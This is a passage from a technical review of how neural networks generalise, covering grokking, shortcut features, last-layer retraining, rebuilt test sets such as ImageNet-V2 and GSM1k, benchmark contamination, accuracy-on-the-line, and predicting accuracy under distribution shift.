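cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This is highest when c is the right answer, but with a single value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network adds up the scores for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

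Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing parts of the computation. Without the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, its performance improved slightly.

They then traced the circuit, the set of parts that carries out this computation, back through training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised answers and did not use the five frequencies. The circuit grew between 1,400 and 9,400 passes. Removing its frequencies damaged the training answers more and more, yet accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. That accuracy rose suddenly only between 9,400 and about 14,000 passes, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. The network therefore contained much of the right mechanism for thousands of passes while still failing the test. These measurements require knowing the finished circuit,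 so they can't predict when another network will grok.

### From lazy to rich

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay in grokking to a late start to feature learning. The network first fits the training data with its initial features, which generalise badly, and later learns better ones. In their main example, the right answer depends on the square of one combination of D input numbers. A "lazy" network, which keeps its initial features, needs roughly D² examples to learn this rule, while a network that learns features needs roughly D. With 100 input numbers, grokking should therefore occur between about 100 and 10,000 examples. With fewer, the network can't learn the rule, and with many more, training and test error fall together.

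If the explanation is right, changing the scale of the output should also change the delay between fitting and generalising. Kumar and colleagues found that the delay grew when they raised the scale and disappeared when they lowered it. Lowering the scale also removed grokking from the type of transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. This is strong evidence because the experiments changed the supposed cause without changing the data.

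The role of weight decay is less clear. Nanda and colleagues' networks didn't grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, but the run by Power and colleagues described above used no weight decay. Kumar and colleagues obtained grokking with plain gradient descent while the norm of the weights increased, so shrinking weights can't be the general cause. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), the transition tends to be later and less sharp without weight decay. The paper describes a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution, then a slow drift towards the rich solution. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between the size of the weights and delayed generalisation as unclear.

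Varma and colleagues propose instead that a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one, and that weight decay favours whichever produces the answers with smaller weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits this account with predicting two effects before anyone had observed them. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised falls back to memorising when training continues on too little data. In "semi-grokking", the delayed improvement stops short of perfect accuracy.

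Feature learning can't fully explain grokking, because Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which has no features to learn. They also induced it by adding input dimensions containing spurious information. The long delay before generalisation may result mostly from unusual settings. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) treats grokking as a result of poorly chosen starting weights, a problem that smaller starting weights or larger target values can fix.

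### Predictive features and available features

When several features predict the answer, a network may use only some of them. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images of objects whose shape, texture and colour they controlled. To measure what a network represented, they trained a linear classifier to read each property from the network's internal activity. Even in an untrained network, colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture.

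When two properties predicted the label equally well, training favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as in the untrained network. The less favoured feature sometimes became harder to read from the network than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. A second experiment used 32-bit strings with an easy feature and a hard one, which required comparing bits with one another. The hard feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time, but in some cases a less reliable easy feature still suppressed it.

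*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls the ease of extracting a feature its availability, and varies it independently of how well the feature predicts the label. According to its theory, a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs inevitably favours available features, sometimes over more predictive ones, while a linear model does not. When the data determine a single best linear fit, making a feature's values ten times as large only makes its weight ten times as small, and the predictions stay the same. The original two-weight model was also linear, but it followed whichever feature had the larger values because its two training examples allowed many perfect fits.

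In practice, a shortcut's availability is hard to separate from how well it predicts the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained models and found that it rose as the shortcut became more predictive. The measure also missed a shortcut if the network had learned another one first.

Gradient starvation is one reason an available feature can keep a network from learning others. With the logistic loss, each example's gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + eᵘ), where u is the score multiplied by the correct label. At u = 0 this factor is 0.5. Once the network has used an easy feature to raise u to 5, the factor is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The same examples then provide almost no gradient for learning a harder feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning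 of rarer ones.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network with 500 hidden units trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. The network used both coordinates when no straight line could separate the classes. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a switch to Adam did not change this.

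Geirhos and colleagues call the result shortcut learning when the network favours a shortcut feature. Availability and gradient starvation do not depend on whether a feature is a shortcut, so they help a network learn the intended feature when that feature is easier to extract.

### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the intended feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with Waterbirds, a data set of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. Land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water, but 240 of the 4,795 training images break the pattern. Each combination of bird type and background forms a group, and worst-group accuracy is the network's lowest accuracy on any group.

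A network trained in the ordinary way reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 per cent on the original images and 93.7 per cent when the same birds appeared against plain grey backgrounds. For another network, trained without any of the exceptional images, the figures were 38.4 and 94 per cent. This second network could evidently recognise the birds, but the original backgrounds outweighed them. The output scores behave almost like the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background, so a strong enough background can reverse a correct judgement about the bird.

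This suggests a cheap repair. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the network's features, discarded its last layer, and trained a new one on a small set with equal numbers from each group. They tried it on four data sets:

| Data set and task | Shortcut | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: land or water bird | background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
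| CelebA: blond hair or not | gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences are related | words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments: toxic comment or not | mention of a social group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its frequency in the training data. They fell in all four cases because the shortcuts help on new samples from the training distribution. A developer who compared the two Waterbirds networks on an ordinary test would pick the one that does worse when bird and background conflict.

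The bird features may have come partly from ImageNet, since the Waterbirds network was first trained on those photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on the kind of two-part images that Shah and colleagues had used. When the shortcut was a digit and the intended feature was an item of clothing, a new last layer recovered the clothing feature even though the digit had predicted the clothing in every training image. When the intended feature was a car or truck, recovery was good only if the digit failed to predict the vehicle in a few training images. The total neglect of the intended feature that Shah and colleagues reported therefore seems to require both a perfect shortcut and a large difference in difficulty between the two features.

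Reading a feature from a network doesn't prove that the network learned it in training. Hermann and Lampinen could identify letters from an untrained network's activity with over 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 4.3 per cent for guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues checked their digit-and-object networks against a baseline for this reason. Training a new last layer also has limits. When an object's texture and shape conflicted, a network trained on ImageNet classified the object by its shape 21.4 per cent of the time. A new last layer, trained on images without the usual textures, raised this to 34.0 per cent, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4 per cent.

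A network that has learned the right feature may still rely on a shortcut instead, so it can succeed on ordinary inputs and fail on unusual ones. Retraining the final layer on a small balanced set may be enough to fix this, but building that set requires knowing what the shortcut is. If the network hasn't learned the feature, its inner layers need more training too.

### Features that people do not perceive

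Balancing a data set also assumes that people can recognise the shortcut. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, 2019) attribute such errors to "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but that tiny changes to the input can reverse.

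*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) describes an experiment in which images were altered so that a network assigned them to a wrong class, then labelled with that class. The new data set looked mislabelled to a person, but a second network trained on it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class in natural photographs. This also helps to explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both can learn the same patterns.

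The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) argues that these features are not just noise in a particular training set. People may fail to notice them because human eyesight and pattern recognition are limited. A network that uses them does well on new samples from the same distribution because the features do predict the labels there. But testers can't list features that people don't perceive, so they can't check them one by one.

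### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

Models trained on a vast range of images and text can still learn shortcuts, even though their training data includes many exceptions to any simple pattern. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that answer questions about pictures on 124 misleading patterns found in realistic tasks, and even the best models often relied on them. Further training on artificial examples helped with patterns left out of that training, so the models had learned something more general than a list of exceptions. It also lowered their overall performance, much as the new last layers had lowered average accuracy.

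The benchmark consists of patterns selected for being misleading, so it can't show how often shortcuts cause errors in ordinary use. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since appeared. The results do show that large-scale pretraining had not eliminated shortcut errors by then.

### Comparing the three accounts

The capacity, implicit-bias and feature-learning accounts make similar predictions for fresh draws but differ for shifted inputs:

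| Account | Fresh draws | Inputs from a different distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Error stays close to training error if the class has low capacity or the trained network has a short description | No useful forecast without measuring how far the distributions differ and whether one rule suits both |
| Implicit bias | Error is low if the rules that training favours suit the task | The network follows the favoured rule, whether or not it still gives right answers |
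| Feature learning | Error is low if the output relies on predictive features, intended or not | Answers stay right where those features still go with the right label |

Feature-learning accounts are compatible in principle with those based on compressibility or implicit bias. Wilson, who explains generalisation by compressibility, lists representation learning among the things that set deep networks apart. Feature learning also depends on the architecture and the training procedure, so it is partly a form of implicit bias. Researchers disagree about how much each account explains without the others.

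Grokking distinguishes between some versions of these accounts. The network fits its training data almost perfectly both before and after it generalises, and the capacity of its class stays the same, so capacity can't explain the difference. A compression bound might, if the network's shortest description gets shorter when the circuit replaces the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues found that the weights became concentrated on fewer frequencies in the last phase, which suggests that it does. Compressing the network at intervals during training would test this directly. If test accuracy rose while the compressed size stayed the same, compression wouldn't explain the improvement.

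One could separate the effect of a bias fixed at the start of training from that of feature learning by training the same architecture in the lazy and feature-learning regimes until each network fits the data, then comparing the networks on inputs whose features conflict. The CIFAR-10 comparison does not do this because the lazy networks never fitted their training images. A similar comparison could test whether volume explains generalisation. If it does, randomly sampled networks that fit the data should resolve conflicts between features in the same way as networks trained by gradient descent.

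For a network that fails on shifted inputs, retraining the last layer is the most informative of these tests. If a network learns only the easiest sufficient feature, as a strict simplicity bias implies, retraining should not fix the failure. This was roughly the result with the digits and vehicles when every training image contained the shortcut. On Waterbirds and CelebA, retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the last layer already had access to the intended feature but had given it too little weight.

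## How well scores carry over to new test sets and new data

To check a test score directly, researchers collect new inputs with known answers and run the same network on them. They have now done this with thousands of networks. A test score often predicts well which of two models will do better on new data. It predicts how far accuracy will drop only when combined with other data from the new distribution, and it is of very little use for predicting what a model will do with one particular input.

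### Two rebuilt test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the steps used to choose the original test images. For CIFAR-10, they drew new images from the larger collection that the originals came from, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done the first time. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals, and workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk picked out the ones that showed the named object. The new CIFAR-10 test set had 2,000 images, and the new ImageNet test set had 10,000.

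Every network did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 network fell from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent accuracy, which means its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 per cent.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the rise in errors into three parts. Write R̂_old and R̂_new for a network's error on the two test sets, and R_old and R_new for its failure rates on the distributions behind them. Then

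R̂_new − R̂_old = (R_old − R̂_old) + (R_new − R_old) + (R̂_new − R_new)

The adaptivity gap, R_old − R̂_old, is the amount by which years of tuning on the old test set have made the network look better than it is. The distribution gap, R_new − R_old, is the difference in difficulty between the two populations of images. The remainder, R̂_new − R_new, is sampling error in the new test set.

Sampling error is too small to explain the drop, since 10,000 images give a margin of about one point. Adaptivity should hurt later networks most, because their designers had seen more scores on the old test. Gains on the old test would then shrink on the new one. The fitted lines, in per cent, show the opposite:

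CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Both slopes are above 1, so each point gained on the old test brought more than a point on the new one. This makes the distribution gap the most likely cause. But if adaptivity penalised every network by the same amount, the slope would not change, so the experiment can't rule out adaptivity altogether.

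The researchers also showed how easily a test set's distribution can shift. They recorded each photograph's selection frequency, the fraction of workers who picked it as an example of the named object, and built three new versions of the ImageNet test from the same pool. All three had correct labels and an average selection frequency above 70 per cent. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version with the lowest selection frequencies, 3.2 points lower on the middle one and 2.1 points higher on the version with the highest. This range of about 14 points is as wide as the range in accuracy across nearly all the convolutional networks in the study.

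### The order of models

The ranking of the networks hardly changed on either new test. This is good evidence that years of competition on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had produced real improvements, but it is weaker evidence about any two networks with similar scores. The ImageNet models ranged from about 21 to 83 per cent accuracy, and almost any reasonable test would put models so far apart in the right order. The first- and fourth-placed networks were only 0.4 points apart on the original test, and on the new one the first dropped to third and the fourth rose to first.

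The shorter a test is, the larger one model's lead over another must be before it is likely to hold on new questions. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured how often a small part of a benchmark ranked two language models in the same order as the whole. They called a comparison consistent if the two orders agreed at least 80 per cent of the time. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, no method of choosing the questions could consistently rank models 3.5 points apart. Separating models with similar scores often took 250 questions, and with that many, choosing them at random worked about as well as the specialised methods.

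A high overall correlation can hide this problem. When Yauney and colleagues compared only models with eight billion weights on 25 questions, 51 per cent of the pairwise comparisons were unlikely to hold. Models with nearly clean records have the same problem, because they differ by less than most tests can detect.

### Noise in the replication

A flaw in the ImageNet replication made its images harder than intended. Recht and colleagues tried to match the new test's selection frequencies to the old one's, but they estimated each frequency from only about ten workers. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that random errors in these estimates do not cancel out.

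Suppose every coin in one pile always lands heads, and the coins in a second pile are fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and, to match the rigged coins, keeps only the fair ones that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. The two groups have identical records for those ten flips, but on the next ten the fair coins will land heads only about half the time.

The original ImageNet photographs had already passed a quality check, while the new candidates from Flickr included many poor examples. A candidate that scored 75 per cent with ten workers was therefore more likely to have scored that high by chance than an ImageNet photograph with the same score. In a simple model that Engstrom and colleagues use as an illustration, matching with n workers per image gives a set in which a fraction n/(n + α + β) of the new images follows the intended distribution and the rest looks like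 the unfiltered pool. Here α and β describe the spread of selection frequencies in that pool. If both are 2, the unfiltered share is 29 per cent with ten workers and 9 per cent with forty.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers look at each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the old photographs and 80.7 per cent for the new ones, although the earlier measurement had been slightly higher for the new ones. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that 3.6 (plus or minus 1.5) of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained.

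The correction makes the networks look better at handling new samples from the ImageNet distribution. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants to use them, because the two test sets looked alike to the people who built them, yet the networks' accuracy still fell by more than eleven percentage points. The same explanation does not obviously apply to CIFAR-10, where people did about as well on the new images that were hardest for the networks as they did on the original images.

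### New arithmetic problems for language models

Language models carry an additional risk that their training text, which comes largely from the internet, includes the test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They studied GSM8k, a public collection of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. For comparison, they paid people to write 1,205 similar problems without help from any language model, and kept this new set, called GSM1k, private.

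The researchers took more care than most to show that the new problems were no harder than the old ones from GSM8k. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. In 15 minutes, other volunteers solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8k, and so could not have trained on it, also did about equally well on both sets.

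Accuracy fell by up to 8 per cent on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the frontier models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. On 1,205 questions, a score of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, so a consistent drop across a family is stronger evidence than a small drop in any one model.

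Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of the old test tended to have larger drops in accuracy on the new one. The rank correlation was about 0.6, so memorisation probably explains only part of the difference. Even the affected models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, still solved more than half of the new problems, although its accuracy fell by 6 per cent.

Contamination may also do less harm to stronger models. Mistral Large was the only model in its family whose score did not clearly drop, and it seems unlikely that the company had removed the test questions from only that model's training data. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a sufficiently capable model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen some of the answers. Some of the models that Kim and colleagues tested in 2026 almost never failed on arithmetic problems with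 changed names and numbers, which fits this explanation. However, these tests all cover easy arithmetic, and a model that can solve school problems without remembering the answers may still benefit from remembering answers to hard ones.

### When the test itself is wrong

A new test set can reveal that scores on the old one were inflated, but sometimes the old one has other faults too. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems. A model has to fix a program, and automatic checks decide whether the fix works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit that found frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. The auditors also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

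At least 82 of the problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, are faulty. A capable programmer who had never seen them would probably fail some because of these faults, while a model that had memorised the accepted solutions would pass. A clean record on such a test is therefore a reason to suspect contamination. A larger sample of problems with the same faults would not help, because the rule of three and similar bounds hold only if the test marks failures correctly.

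### Accuracy on the line

The rebuilt image tests were designed to stay close to the original distribution. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined whether the same regularity holds when the test data are deliberately chosen to differ. They evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, each on a test set that matched its training distribution and on a shifted one. The shifted sets included satellite images from later years, photographs with artificial fog, and wildlife camera images from new locations.

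On many of these shifts the models fell close to a straight line after a probit transform of both accuracies. The transform uses the bell curve of the normal distribution. Let Φ(z) be the share of the curve that lies below z standard deviations from the mean. The probit Φ⁻¹ runs this backwards, so it turns 50 per cent into 0, 84.1 per cent into 1, 97.7 per cent into 2 and 99.87 per cent into 3. It stretches the top of the scale, where a small gain in accuracy removes a large share of the remaining errors. The line is

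Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

where a and b are the same for all models but differ from one shift to another. The fit explained 99.7 per cent of the variation between models on one rebuilt version of CIFAR-10 and 98.4 per cent on the satellite images. Changing the size of a network, training it for longer or giving it more data from the original distribution moved it along the line but not off it.

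Recht and colleagues had already proposed a simple model in which such a line appears. Suppose that each image has a difficulty τ, each network has a skill s, and the network gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the network's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

The probit of this accuracy is a straight-line function of s. The same is true for a second test set with a different μ and σ, so the two probits lie on a line when plotted against each other. The model treats skill as a single number, so it cannot represent one network being good at shapes and another at backgrounds. Its inventors offered it as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

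A line of this kind has an uncomfortable implication for models with nearly clean records. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, give a = 0.842 and b = −0.216 for the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test of Recht and colleagues. Putting different accuracies into the formula gives these failure rates:

| Failure rate on the old test | Predicted failure rate on the new test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
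| 10% | 19.4% | 1.9 |
| 5% | 12.1% | 2.4 |
| 1% | 4.1% | 4.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.85% | 8.5 |

The drop in accuracy gets smaller as the models improve, but the ratio between the failure rates grows. The last row is extrapolated from the formula, not measured, because it lies beyond the accuracy of the networks Recht and colleagues tested. For a network with a perfect score on the old CIFAR-10 test, the untransformed line predicts failures on 3.7 per cent of the new test, whereas the probit line predicts none. We cannot tell from weaker models which prediction is more accurate for a network with a clean record.

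### Shifts without a line

Miller and colleagues also report several shifts on which accuracy on familiar data poorly predicted accuracy on new data. The clearest example is Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images used to test whether models can detect breast cancer in tissue from a hospital absent from training. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models with 95 per cent accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent. The spread remained when the researchers averaged each model type's accuracy over ten training runs.

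Some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 also broke the pattern. When the researchers added independent random noise to each pixel, the line explained only 44 per cent of the variation. With noise that had the same statistical structure as the photographs, so that neighbouring pixels changed together, the figure rose to 93 per cent. The relationship was also weak in one version of the wildlife-camera task.

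Pretraining on other data can change the relationship between a network's accuracy on the original test set and its accuracy on new data. On wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different trend from those trained from scratch, possibly because ImageNet shows animals from more angles. On satellite images, which are all taken from above, pretraining raised both accuracies but left the trend unchanged. In another experiment, ImageNet networks classified CIFAR-10 images without any training on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy dropped less on a rebuilt test set than that of networks trained on CIFAR-10, but it still dropped. Part of the usual loss therefore seems to come from fitting the peculiarities of the original images, and part from the new images being harder.

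A calculation by Miller and colleagues helps to show when a line should appear. They consider two classes whose inputs form round clouds of points centred on μ and −μ, with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ has the familiar accuracy Φ(z), where z = θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖) and ‖θ‖ is the norm of the weights. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves the centres by β in some direction Δ. The new accuracy is then

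Φ((α/γ)z + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

If Δ is a random direction in d dimensions, θ·Δ/‖θ‖ is typically about 1/√d. This is close to zero when d is large, which leaves a line with slope α/γ. But if the shift is in a direction that some classifiers rely on and others don't, the last term is large and differs between them. This happens with shortcuts. For example, moving cows from grass to sand is a small change among all the possible changes to a photograph, but it matters to a network that uses the ground to recognize cows.

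### When better scores go with worse results

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found several real data sets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on shifted data. The retrained last layers on Waterbirds showed a similar trade-off. Teney and colleagues point out that many studies use familiar accuracy to decide which models to keep. This discards the models that do best under the shift, so the trade-off cannot show up in those studies' results.

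In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) deliberately reversed the usual positive relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. They coloured handwritten digits so that the colour partly predicted whether the digit was below five, gave some of the training images wrong labels, and trained networks until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. The shifted test had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and answer. With few wrong training labels, networks that did better on the familiar distribution also did better on the shifted one, but with many wrong labels they did worse on it.

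The researchers repeated the experiment with more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the type of object partly depended on the region of the world. When half of the labels were randomly replaced and the networks fitted all the labels, the relationship was again negative. It was positive when the labels were correct, and positive but weaker when the researchers stopped training early or otherwise kept the networks from fitting the noise. The regional pattern alone was therefore not enough to make the relationship negative.

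The cause resembles the stored noise in Nagarajan and Kolter's classifier. To fit a wrong label, a network has to use some accidental detail of that example, so it gives weight to many features that have nothing to do with the right answer. On familiar data, the effects of these features mostly cancel out. A shift in the data that moves many of them in an unfavourable direction can make their combined effect larger than that of the useful features.

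For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues put a lower limit on the damage. Suppose that it uses k nuisance features, each with a weight between τ and M in size, and that it gives no input a score above C. Let γ measure how strongly the average shift pushes against these weights, and σ how much the shift varies from case to case. An input with a positive score then changes class with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

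Γ = k(τγ − C/k)²/(2σ²M²)

provided that C is no larger than kτγ. Take τ = M = 0.1, γ = σ = 1 and C = 5. With 60 nuisance features, at least 56 per cent of such inputs change class. With 100, practically all of them do.

More training data can lower accuracy on shifted data, because at a constant rate of labelling errors a larger training set contains more wrong labels to fit. In a simulation with a linear model, adding noisy data raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data. The noise in the satellite experiment was much heavier than ordinary labelling mistakes, so these results show that a reversal can happen and why, but not how common it is in practice.

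### Estimating accuracy without labels

Even where scores on the original and new data fall along a line, a developer needs the line's slope and intercept to predict the size of a drop. Finding them normally requires correct labels for data from the new distribution. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between networks can often replace those labels. Two networks agree on an input if they give it the same label, whether or not that label is correct, so measuring agreement requires no labelled data.

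Researchers measured how often each pair of networks gave the same answer on familiar inputs and on shifted ones. When the networks' accuracies on the two kinds of input lay on a line, so did these agreement rates, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. On CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, for example, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239 on a probit scale. A network with 95 per cent accuracy on clear images has a probit of 1.645, so the agreement line predicts a probit of 1.645 × 0.870 − 0.239 = 1.19 in fog, or 88.3 per cent accuracy. The accuracy line, which is fitted using the correct answers, predicts 87.4 per cent.

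A refined version of the method also uses how often the network being evaluated agrees with each of the others. Its average error was below about two points on most shifts with a clear line, although it reached 3.9 on one of the rebuilt CIFAR-10 tests. On Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs it was about five points. Users get some warning of these larger errors, because the agreements don't form a clear line on those data sets either. Snapshots of a single network taken during training can replace the collection of separate networks, but the errors are somewhat larger. The match between the two lines seems to occur only in neural networks, and nobody has fully explained it.

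The method can't detect a shortcut that all the networks share. If they all recognised cows by the grass around them, agreement would stay at 100 per cent on photographs of cows on beaches, and the forecast would show no drop in accuracy.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted data sets. It scored how well each method ranked the models, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the right order and −1 for the exact reverse. Two of the better methods were agreement and a confidence threshold. The threshold is set so that the fraction of familiar inputs on which the model's confidence exceeds it equals the model's accuracy on those inputs. The model's predicted accuracy on new inputs is then the fraction of them on which its confidence exceeds the same threshold.

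| Data set | What differs | Agreement | Confidence threshold | Methods above 0.7 (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | artificial distortions | 0.99 | 0.95 | 9 |
| NICO++ | backgrounds | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | rebuilt test set | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| iWildCam | camera locations | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | hospitals | −0.64 | 0.30 | 2 |
| CelebA | blond men only | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0 |
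| CheXpert | chest X-rays of ill women only | −0.53 | 0.05 | 1 |

Most methods worked on artificial distortions, which most tests in earlier papers had used. They did worst on small groups for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. In CelebA, where gender is the shortcut, the networks confidently label blond men as not blond, and a method that relies on confidence counts these mistakes as correct. To check whether small groups are difficult in themselves, Yu and colleagues predicted accuracy separately for each category of another data set without such a strong misleading pattern, and found average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. The methods therefore fail where a developer most needs a warning. Some would have chosen nearly the worst model available, and on Waterbirds one method had a rank correlation of −0.96.

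### From one benchmark to another

Buyers of language models often have scores on general benchmarks and want to know how well the models will do a particular kind of work. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied this using a public leaderboard from July 2026. The main analysis used 96 versions of frontier models that all had scores on the same twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work, such as producing professional documents or operating a computer through typed commands.

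The benchmarks agreed closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs. Zhu then predicted each work benchmark from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77 per cent of the differences between models, and a summary with three numbers per model explained 81 per cent. This advantage disappeared when Zhu used methods based on decision trees. A company that knows a model's general score can therefore make a fair guess at its score on a new benchmark of this kind.

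Much of that success comes from general progress, since newer models tend to be better at everything. A model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. The correlation across the whole leaderboard therefore overstates how well the predictions can separate two models released in the same month. Predictions from the plain average were typically off by 0.47 standard deviations. If the errors for two models are independent and normally distributed, a model predicted to lead by 0.2 standard deviations has only about a 62 per cent chance of actually being ahead.

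Zhu's test was also easier than most real cases, because the predictors for each work benchmark included the other three. Earlier in 2026, Wan and colleagues compared ten models and found that, in most comparisons, benchmarks designed for particular occupations predicted scores on one of these work benchmarks at least as well as general benchmarks did. Both studies predicted benchmark scores from other benchmark scores, without measuring how well the models did for actual customers.

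Zhu reports on an index of AI prices adjusted for benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. Contamination that helps most models by a similar amount can thus make all the scores too high while leaving the models in the right order.

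### Predicting one answer

None of these correlations determines what a model will do with a particular input. Two classifiers that are each right on 90 per cent of a test may make the same mistakes, or entirely different ones and so disagree on a fifth of the inputs. On Camelyon17, a model's score at familiar hospitals did not predict even its average score at a new one, so it could hardly have predicted which patients' images the model would misread.

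Information about the input itself helps more. The photographs that most workers recognised were also easier for the networks, and Recht and colleagues found that convolutional networks shared many of their errors on CIFAR-10. If several similar networks have failed on an image, their failures predict the next network's answer better than its average score does. This works only to the extent that the networks have learned similar features. Under some shifts, even copies of one network can have unrelated results when they differ only in the random numbers used for training.

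## Retraining experiments with equal test scores and different behaviour

If researchers train the same network twice on the same data, the two copies usually get nearly the same test score but end up with different weights. The difference comes from the random seed, a number that initializes the random-number generator used to set the starting weights and the order of the training examples. By changing only the seed, researchers can make dozens of copies with nearly equal test scores and compare them on inputs outside the test.

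Researchers compare the retrained copies using a stress test, an evaluation on inputs chosen to reveal behaviour that ordinary test scores do not determine. If copies with equal ordinary test scores get very different stress test results, those scores could not have predicted the results.

### Ambiguous data and rewarded shortcuts

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, in which networks with equal test scores can behave differently on other inputs, from cases in which the training data reward a shortcut. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious moles. The ink records a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information that the photograph doesn't show, so a network that ignored the ink would score worse on the test. We can therefore expect all high-scoring copies to use it. When a training procedure is underspecified, a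 network can score just as well without the shortcut, and whether a particular copy relies on it depends on chance.

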